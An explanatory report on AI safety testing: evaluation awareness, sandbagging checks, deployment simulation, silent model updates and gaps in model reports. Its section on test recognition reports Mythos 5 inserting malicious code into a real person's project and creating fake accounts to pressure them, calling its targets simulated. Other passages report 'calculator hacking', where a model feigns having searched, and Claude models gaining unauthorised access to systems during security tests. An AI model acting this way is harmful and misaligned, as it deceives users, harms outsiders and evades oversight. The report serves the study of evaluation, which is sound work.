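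Tang and colleagues collected 700 such moments from real phone sessions in more than 130 apps and asked eight agents for their next action. They classified each action as safe, unsafe or doing nothing useful. The table shows results for four of the agents on the 684 cases in the main analysis. A conventional test might report only the last column, the share of cases without an unsafe action.

| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | No harm done |
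|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 92.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 75.4% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |

AutoGLM 9B scores slightly better on safety than Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last column. Its good score comes mostly from failing to do anything relevant, and it chose the safe action less than a third as often as Gemini did.

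An agent that has a low unsafe rate because it often fails to act may become less safe when it is upgraded. AutoGLM's unsafe rate was 9.5%, but when it took a relevant action, it chose the unsafe one a third of the time. If an improved version could handle every screen but kept the same judgement, its unsafe rate would rise to about 33%. This is only an illustration, because the improved version might also have better judgement. Across the eight agents, general skill with a phone did not reliably predict safer choices.

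The study covers one decision at a time, so it can't show how often an agent would reach a risky screen during a whole task or whether it would correct a mistake later. The sorting also required some judgement, and two experts agreed on 86.1% of a representative sample. But testers can make the same distinction in almost any safety test. For example, a chatbot that returned an error message to every request would get full marks on a test that checked only for harmful answers.

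### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability, or apparent ability, to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass and still be unsafe in use. Evaluation awareness can therefore make an unsafe product more likely to pass, and a pass is then weaker evidence of safety, as measured by the likelihood ratio.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

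A weakness of these measurements is that they depend partly on the source of the conversations. Every judge rated real conversations written by Claude models as more natural than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The source alone explained about 11% of the variation in the judges' ratings, and Li and colleagues found that it could change which model appeared most aware.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does, as Apollo Research's examination of GPT-5.5 shows. Apollo, which tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly. It gave the model reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third.

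OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's written reasoning showed moderate or strong signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples with this incentive, and in 0% of the comparison samples without it. The model may have answered honestly because it is honest, or because it saw what the testers were looking for, and the scores don't show which.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters in practice that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether models comply with requests differently when they think their answers are being observed. Only five of 25 models showed a gap above 1%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models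 said they were in a test. It also describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently under test, so such behaviour is at least possible. One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

A low rate of such statements is also inconclusive, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this caveat about its own check, which compares how often the model mentions testing in safety evaluations and in real use. A much higher rate in the evaluations suggests that they look artificial. Similar rates are more reassuring, but they don't prove that the model was unaware of being tested.

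The opposite mistake, treating real people as simulated, can be just as dangerous. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test. It also created fake accounts to press that person to accept the code. In its reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as simulated.

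Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. They took the summary of Mythos 5's work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. When asked directly after about four additions, the model said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

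Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do real harm. As in Alt's robot tasks, a test made of questions would have given false reassurance. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, but its restraint may not carry over to real work. In its reasoning, it more often considered that someone might be testing its alignment, which generally led it to hold back. The researchers left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

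Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour in a simulation seriously even when the model's output correctly states that nothing is real. Mythos 5 also produced this statement when it was false. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so its good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety. The researchers ran the models with their cyber filters switched off, so the attack rates apply to the unfiltered models and may overstate what a customer could get the products to do.

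### Simulating deployment before release

One way to make a test look less like a test is to build it from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
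2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the result with the forecast.

Most safety tests lack the last step. A pass rate on invented requests is not a prediction that anyone can check against later results, unlike a forecast of "12 cases per 100,000 replies".

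The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, developers' direct use of the models, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The results therefore apply better to ordinary chat than to OpenAI's products as a whole.

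The simulations seemed to avoid most of the cues that reveal a test. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Typical cues were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". On this measure and two others, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real ones.

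### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real requests that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They first used each method to predict whether a given type of harmful content would become more or less common with the next model. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and the challenging prompts in 54%.

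These percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the challenging prompts seven. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses involved extremism, where they drew no unsafe answers from any of the models and so could not indicate the direction of change. Real use did produce unsafe answers on extremism, at rates of up to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Across all 27 cases, including those where little changed, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

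Forecast rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between the two on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next, so even a crude forecast would correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that the rates had not changed since GPT-5.2.

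The study's main hypothesis, which Williams and colleagues had publicly registered, was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour better than that simple assumption, which uses the previous model's rates. The results did not support the hypothesis. The simulation was closer for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average error was not lower (p = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates had changed by at least 1.5 times, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates had changed less.

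The simulation forecast rates more accurately than the challenging prompts in six of the nine categories where both gave an estimate (p = 0.047). The researchers don't treat this as confirming their second hypothesis, because they had to correct an error in the comparison after seeing the results. They had also improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the outcomes, so the forecasts were blind but some were made after the release.

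The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate had been 11.0, so the rate more than tripled when the simulation had predicted a steep fall.

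Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between their simulation software and the live service. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, which should have reproduced its real rates but didn't. If the simulation had matched the live service exactly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The 21-fold miss therefore came more from not testing the product as users receive it than from a lack of realistic requests. The same method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared.

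### Which tests predict use

The best predictor in these studies is a sample of recent, ordinary conversations run through a close copy of the product. Older or less similar conversations predict less accurately. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat results still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of comparisons. Outside evaluators, who can't see a company's private conversations, can therefore make useful but rougher forecasts.

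Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and services that may have changed. Letting an unreleased agent use the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI's researchers instead used another model to imitate the tools, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge comparing simulated sessions with real ones mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the model had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A judge who couldn't tell them apart would be wrong half the time. The simulated sessions therefore look realistic, but the researchers have not yet reported how well they predict what a new agent does after release.

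Simulations of ordinary conversations will usually miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Ordinary conversations also contain few determined attackers, and an attacker will change tactics when a new model refuses. For these risks, testers still need deliberately difficult tests with large budgets, even though failure rates in those tests don't predict the rates in normal use.

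OpenAI also used resampled conversations before it released GPT-5.5, and a smaller company could do something similar. Before replacing the model behind its customer-service assistant, the company could run a few thousand past requests through the complete new assistant and compare the failures with those of the old one. If its forecast errors were as large as OpenAI's, a forecast of 20 failures per 10,000 replies would mean a real rate of perhaps 4 to 100 per 10,000. That range is wide, but the company could check it within weeks. The 96.7% refusal rate on 120 invented requests gives no such range for what customers will see.

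## Whether the tested version is the one in use

Companies keep changing their products after testing, so an accurate report can describe a version of a chatbot that customers can no longer use. A company can also test a version that it never releases, as Meta did when it entered a special version of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard.

Suppose the company with the customer-service assistant measures a 96.7% refusal rate on the live product in March. In April its supplier updates the underlying model, and in May an engineer loosens a filter that was blocking ordinary questions about refunds. In June the company's website still shows 96.7%. The March test was sound, but nobody knows the refusal rate of the assistant customers now use.

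### What changes after a test

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes into three layers. The first is the model. A provider can train it further, replace it with a smaller model trained to imitate it, or *quantize* it, which means storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) less precisely so that it costs less to run.

The second layer is the system around the model. The provider may rewrite the system prompt, adjust the classifiers that screen requests and answers, add a tool, change the documents that the model can search, or limit how much computing each answer uses. It may also change how requests are routed between models. If a new router sent 30% of harmful requests to a cheaper model that refuses only 80% of them, the assistant's overall refusal rate would fall from 96.7% to about 92%, even though the model tested in March had not changed.

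The third layer is how people reach the model. A chatbot and a programming interface (API) may use the same model name with different versions, instructions or filters. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not have those filters. Of the providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied, seven offer both a chatbot and an API, and none of those seven disclosed which dated version the chatbot was running. A researcher who tests the API therefore can't be sure that the results hold for the chatbot.

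Abraham and Bucknall define a *silent update* as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not disclose. Loosening a filter without telling anyone counts, even if the model's weights stay the same. Small differences of this kind can matter a lot, as they did in OpenAI's 21-fold forecasting error for GPT-5.4.

### Aliases and snapshots

A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An *alias*, such as gpt-5, is a name that the provider can point to a new snapshot at any time. Aliases are convenient because a customer's software gets the newer model without anyone editing the code, but this also means the model can change without anyone at the customer's company noticing.

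DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind that name over the next 19 months, about one every two months. A year-old safety report on "deepseek-chat" would typically have been five or six releases out of date. DeepSeek recorded the changes in its public release notes, but a developer who looked only at the name in the code would not have seen them.

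Anthropic and Google also tell customers about this in their documentation. Anthropic says that its aliases move to newer versions over time, and Google says that an auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model. A customer who wants a test result to stay relevant can *pin* a snapshot, which means requesting it by its exact identifier. This keeps the model the same until the provider retires the snapshot, but the filters and routing around it may still change.

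### What an outsider can check

Abraham and Bucknall examined how well the public can connect safety tests to the models in service. They looked at nine companies that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, which sell access to models, often ones made by other developers. Their scorecard has 29 questions, plus four more for hosts, about topics such as version names, release notes and safety reports.

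One person did all the scoring, following rules fixed in advance and recording a source for every score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not score the companies independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. Wherever every company scored zero, the researchers went looking for counterexamples. The main results for the nine providers were:

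| Practice | Providers |
|---|---|
| Uses dated or otherwise versioned model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes a list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact snapshot tested in its safety report | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets an outsider link a served response to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

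Release notes provide little of the missing information. Eight of the nine providers publish them, mostly to announce new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how existing models behave, and two point out changes that affect safety.

A long safety report can still leave the tested version unclear. OpenAI's 40-page system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't identify the snapshot that produced them. API customers can request the snapshot dated 7 August 2025, but an auditor who wanted to repeat the tests would have to guess whether that was the one tested.

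Anthropic came closest to showing that the tested version is the one in use. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by name. For some dangerous-capability figures, however, Anthropic reported the highest score from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to estimate what the model could do if misused, but the score may not describe any version that customers can use.

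The zero in the last row of the table depends on Abraham and Bucknall's strict standard, which requires that outsiders be able to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers in use match those in the evaluation. A version name in an API response does not prove this, because the provider supplies the name. A regulator investigating a provider for suspected model swapping needs such proof, but a buyer who trusts Anthropic to label its models honestly can already match Opus 4.7 to its system card.

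The study measures disclosure, so it can't show how often a tested model differs from the one in service. Abraham and Bucknall had no access to the weights or filters of closed models, and they warn against reading a low score as evidence of misconduct. A provider that changed nothing could get the same score as one that changed its filters every week. The published result may still be correct, but buyers often can't tell from public information.

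Outsiders could look for changes by running their own tests, but many providers' terms of service discourage this. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere's terms do so explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses against using the service to build competing products, which a company could plausibly apply to benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. Academic safety testers are very different from direct competitors, so "six of nine" may overstate how many providers would object to their work, but the uncertainty could still put off a researcher who can't afford a lawyer. Cohere had the highest score as a percentage of the points available to it, so a provider with good documentation may still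 restrict outsiders from checking it.

### Government tests of downloaded models

Governments can avoid some of these problems when they test open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has tested several from Chinese companies. It can download the weights and run them on its own servers, so it can know exactly which model it tested. But many people use the same models through the developer's website or a hosting service, where the filters and settings may be different.

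CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is unusually clear about which versions were tested. CAISI downloaded the models' weights from Z.ai and DeepSeek instead of using either company's API or any other host. In an appendix, it warns that tests of those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

CAISI also tried to match what Z.ai's customers receive. It ran a quantized version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version, and it used Z.ai's recommended settings. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for errors in its set-up. But those scores came from science and mathematics questions, so matching them is weak evidence that Z.ai's service would refuse the same requests.

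In the safeguard tests, the US models ran with the filters that the public encounters, while GLM-5.2 ran without any added filters, as it would on a user's own server. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software. This comparison makes sense for a government worried about attackers, who can download the weights and even remove the model's own refusals. It is less useful to a company choosing between two hosted chatbots, because Z.ai may have filters that CAISI did not test.

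CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the leading US models with their outer filters switched off, to measure the most the models could do. Those scores are also for versions that ordinary customers can't get.

CAISI (2026) took a similar approach with DeepSeek V4 Pro, running the model itself with the recommended settings and reproducing one of DeepSeek's scores. It judged the model to be about eight months behind the leading US models, whereas by DeepSeek's own figures, it was about level with models released two months earlier. A faulty copy of the model is unlikely to explain the difference, since CAISI reproduced that score. CAISI attributes the difference to the choice of benchmarks.

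NIST's September 2025 press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, gave less detail about an earlier set of DeepSeek tests. It reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common *jailbreak*, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the US comparison models. The press release does not describe how CAISI ran the models, so a user of DeepSeek's app could easily take the 94% as a finding about the app.

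TechRepublic's news article about the tests, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports the missing detail, which is that the weights ran locally. The article concludes that the political censorship CAISI found was probably part of the model, because no outside service was filtering the answers. A test of DeepSeek's app alone could not have shown whether the censorship came from the model or from a separate filter.

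It is harder to tell what CAISI tested when it evaluated the Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI did not state whether it had run the weights itself or used a hosted service. It referred readers to its DeepSeek report for the methods, which suggests that it ran the weights.

The next Kimi test, by contrast, probably used a hosted version. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, when Moonshot still planned to release the weights by 27 July. The two institutes ran only a few tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which suggests hosted access, though they did not specify how they had reached the model. Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop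 it from trying.

Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed reported. Anyone running them now can only assume that they behave like the version the institutes tested. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a plan to test Kimi K3 again after the release, on the same basis as the other open-weight models, which the institute tested without using the developers' own services. Comparing the two sets of results would help show whether the first set applies to the released weights.

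### Updates that make products safer

Providers have good reasons to keep changing a product after testing it. A filter may block harmless questions, or someone may publish a new jailbreak after the safety report comes out. If the provider had to finish another full evaluation before releasing a fix, the report would stay accurate, but customers would be using a product with a known fault in the meantime.

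Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't alter or withdraw their copies. UK AISI lists this as an advantage for users, who get a dependable model. But the developer also can't strengthen the safeguards on those copies, monitor misuse or ban an abusive user. In August 2026, Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). With a hosted model, the company could have kept improving them after the launch.

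Security may also be a reason to keep some details private, because an attacker who could read a filter's exact rules could more easily write requests that get past them. Publishing the date the filter changed would reveal much less, but would still warn a buyer that an older test might no longer apply.

### Closing the gap

The first steps would take very little work. A provider could include the exact snapshot identifier in its safety report, publish a list of its aliases and keep a dated log of changes to filters, prompts and routing. Abraham and Bucknall found that some providers already do the first two, at least in part.

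Replicate, one of the hosts in the study, identifies each version of a model by a *content hash*, a short code calculated from its files that changes if the files do. An evaluator can record the code during a test and request the same version later. The customer still has to trust the host to run the files that match the code, so the code alone doesn't prove that the tested version is in use. If a product's filters and routing run on separate systems, a hash of the model alone would also miss many of the changes that matter.

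Abraham and Bucknall propose linking a provider's duties to the type of change. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would require a new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a component such as a filter would require a log entry. A provider could therefore fix a jailbreak immediately and log the fix afterwards, unless the fix greatly changed how the model behaved. They also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research or oversight.

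They expect providers to resist because the rules would raise compliance costs, expose them to more audits and leave them less freedom to change their products. Someone would also have to decide how much drift is too much, since the thresholds in the proposal are only illustrations. A provider could keep its scores steady on the official test questions while its product changed in other ways. Changing the questions regularly would make this harder but would not prevent it.

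A buyer can act without waiting for new rules. Singapore AISI recommends preparing a set of repeatable tests before release and deciding in advance how often to rerun them and which results should trigger action. The company with the customer-service assistant could pin its model to one snapshot, record the snapshot and the date, and rerun its 120 harmful requests every month and after every change it learns about.

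Such a small test would catch only large changes. If the true refusal rate fell from 96.7% to 90%, an ordinary significance test comparing the two totals would detect the fall only about half the time, and would almost always miss a fall to 95%. The company would learn more by comparing the answers one by one and examining any request that the assistant refused in March and now accepts.

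## What model cards and evaluation reports leave unsaid

Suppose the company with the customer-service assistant publishes its test results, but the report has no result on whether the assistant would give one customer's address to another. A buyer worried about privacy can't tell why it's missing, and the possible reasons call for very different responses.

### Four reasons for a missing result

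| Reason | What happened at the company | What a buyer who knew would do |
|---|---|---|
| Not tested | Nobody tried to get an address out of the assistant | Ask for a test or run one |
| Tested but not reported | The assistant gave out addresses in 9 of 50 attempts, and the company left this out | Refuse to buy until the company fixes it |
| Tested without a conclusive result | Testers tried, but the test accounts contained no addresses | Ask for a better test |
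| Not applicable | The assistant has no access to customer records | Move on to other risks |

Readers cannot tell the four apart when a report leaves the subject out. Even when a report mentions a test, readers may not learn that the result was inconclusive if it gives only the overall judgement.

Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR's summary states that it could not establish a limit with these tasks. METR still judged, from all the evidence it had, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. Without the statement about the limit, a reader might assume from this judgement that the model had failed a test of such work.

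Sometimes the developer doesn't know that anything is missing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The discovery led it to revise an earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The earlier omission was unintentional, but it would have reassured readers as much as deliberate concealment.

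A search for failures can also miss some of them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious. The statement "we found three incidents" was true in July, but readers could not judge whether there might be more without knowing how Anthropic had searched.

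### What public records contain

The 2019 proposal for model cards, by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, already had a place for such gaps. In the last of nine suggested sections, on caveats and recommendations, developers were to say whether the results suggested a need for further testing and whether the test data left out any relevant groups of people. One of the sample cards, for software that detects smiles in photographs, included a warning that the results did not capture race or skin type. But developers were not obliged to fill in the section.

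In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined how much information accompanies published test results. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed people who run or rely on evaluations, and built a system that gathers results from leaderboards, testing software and contributors. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For each result, it shows which details are missing, who reported the score and whether other reports agree.

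| Question | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Does the record include the basic settings needed to rerun the test? | 96.5% of results lack at least one |
| How complete is the documentation for a typical benchmark? | 10.7% |
| Has more than one party reported the result? | No, for 98.2% of pairings of a model with a benchmark |
| Do different organisations' scores agree? | 94 of 181 groups of scores differ by more than the 5% threshold |

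For an ordinary test, the basic settings are the maximum length of an answer and the *temperature*, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Tests of agents also need a description of the evaluation plan and its limits, but no agent result in the collection included either. In UK AISI's security tests, raising an agent's token limit improved its performance by up to 59%. If a report omits that limit, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak agent or a low token limit.

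Developers documented their own tests less fully than outsiders did. The collection had results from both the developer and someone else for 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' contained only 16.6% of them on average.

The 10.7% figure probably understates what benchmark authors have published. It means that the typical benchmark had the equivalent of three of the 28 details the system looks for. The system could match only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to the automatically generated descriptions that supply many of those details. For the other 424, a detail may be in the benchmark's original paper but missing from the collection. One of the 28 is also a new, voluntary field that no developer had yet filled in. Still, a buyer who looked only at the collection would find little.

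Similarly, the disagreement in 94 of 181 groups does not show that half of all published scores are unreliable. The 181 groups are the few cases in which several organisations reported the same measure, and the 5% threshold does not allow for chance differences between test runs. When Reuel and colleagues defined multiple reporting more broadly, they found disagreement in only 7.2% of cases. The larger problem for readers is that they usually have no second score to compare.

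Safety benchmark results were less likely than others to come solely from the developer (0.8%, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks). A buyer of an agent is therefore more likely to depend on the seller's own figures.

The system can't tell the four kinds of gap apart. An empty field may mean that the evaluator withheld the information, never recorded it, or published it somewhere the system did not search. But the system does point out the gap. In the version for non-specialists, a missing prompt setting produces the message "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This is more useful to a regulator than a blank field, even though it gives no reason.

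### Three model reports, item by item

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) read three reports closely to examine whether a missing detail would have changed a reader's mind, which a large collection can't show. The reports, all published in spring 2025, were OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers looked at how the reports described tests of whether the models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They compared those descriptions with STREAM, a checklist for reporting such tests that they had helped to write.

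Of the 23 criteria, eight were each fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were met only in part. No report met any of the remaining seven. The account of any single test met far fewer criteria than the reports met together. OpenAI's account of one laboratory test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, but its account of another biological test met only 8 of 22. Anthropic's best account met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

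The reports left out different things:

| Detail | OpenAI o3 | Anthropic Claude 4 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled confidence intervals for a virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' scores on that test | Yes | Yes | No |
| An example question from a chemical or biological test | No | No | No |
| Full details of how testers tried to get the model's best performance | No | No | No |
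| Results that would have changed the overall conclusion | No | No | No |

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. That result looks much more worrying than a modest gain over the previous Gemini. However, the experts took a harder version of the virology test, which makes the model look better than it should.

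OpenAI's report shows how the choice of test version can hide progress. On the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when OpenAI asked them to pick one correct answer from a list. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later asked them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to distinguish the two models. OpenAI mentioned the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after o3's report came out, so OpenAI was not departing from a known standard. But a reader who saw two equal scores could easily have concluded that o3 knew no more about virology than o1.

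Anthropic's report covered a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. The report described their subject in general terms and gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. A score on recall questions would be much weaker evidence of how dangerous the model is than a score on planning questions. Publishing a real question could help an attacker, but Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can remove the most sensitive part, such as the name of a virus or bacterium.

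The last row of the table matters most for judging whether a test was severe. If nobody states which results would have changed the conclusion, readers can't tell whether the developer would have called the model safe whatever the results. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how they would combine into a higher risk rating. Developers have reason to avoid rigid rules in a young field, so Reed and colleagues ask for an indicative list that the developer may later revise.

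The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, and other companies had published less or nothing for their leading models. All three came out before STREAM existed, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone ignored it. Two of the researchers rated most tests separately, settled disagreements with the third and sent their findings to the companies for comment. Other raters might still judge some items differently. The researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and a comparison of the leading reports from late 2026 might well find fewer gaps.

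### Early versions and missing safeguards

A report may describe a test carefully and still leave readers unsure which version took it, as with OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.

The incidents in Anthropic's security tests show why a result should be reported with the model's version and safeguards. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all four, the models ran without the security safeguards that come with released models, a practice Anthropic describes as standard for such tests. The evaluation partner had also accidentally connected the tests to the open internet. The incidents are strong evidence that models of this kind can do serious harm when a test is set up this badly, but much weaker evidence about how often a customer could get the released Opus 4.6 to do the same. Repeating the result without these details could cause a false alarm about the product.

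Reports can also give false reassurance by omitting that a model was tested without safeguards. If the model fails to complete an attack, readers may assume that filters stopped it, when it was just too weak to succeed. A stronger model might succeed, and the test would not show whether filters would stop it.

### Redactions and outside reviews

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August *Risk Report* (2026) openly discusses several kinds of gap. Its section on *misalignment*, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, lists limitations and matters outside its scope under separate headings. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes notes on its coverage of unreleased models, which the public would otherwise know little about.

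Readers of the public version still received less information than outside reviewers did. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the internal version for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

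An evaluator's reason for agreeing that a risk is low affects how long the reassurance lasts. If the risk is low because safeguards work, a somewhat stronger model with the same safeguards may also be acceptable, but if it is low because the model can't do much harm, the next model needs a new assessment. Readers who saw only a news headline that METR agreed with Anthropic could not tell which reason they were relying on.

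The public version left out some examples that the reviewers had seen. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could therefore have had more confidence in the monitoring than METR did.

METR's reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or prevented its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

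METR had much wider access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they know it exists and influenced the outcome.

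METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but, unlike Anthropic, concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter, but it would have let other researchers offer their own interpretations.

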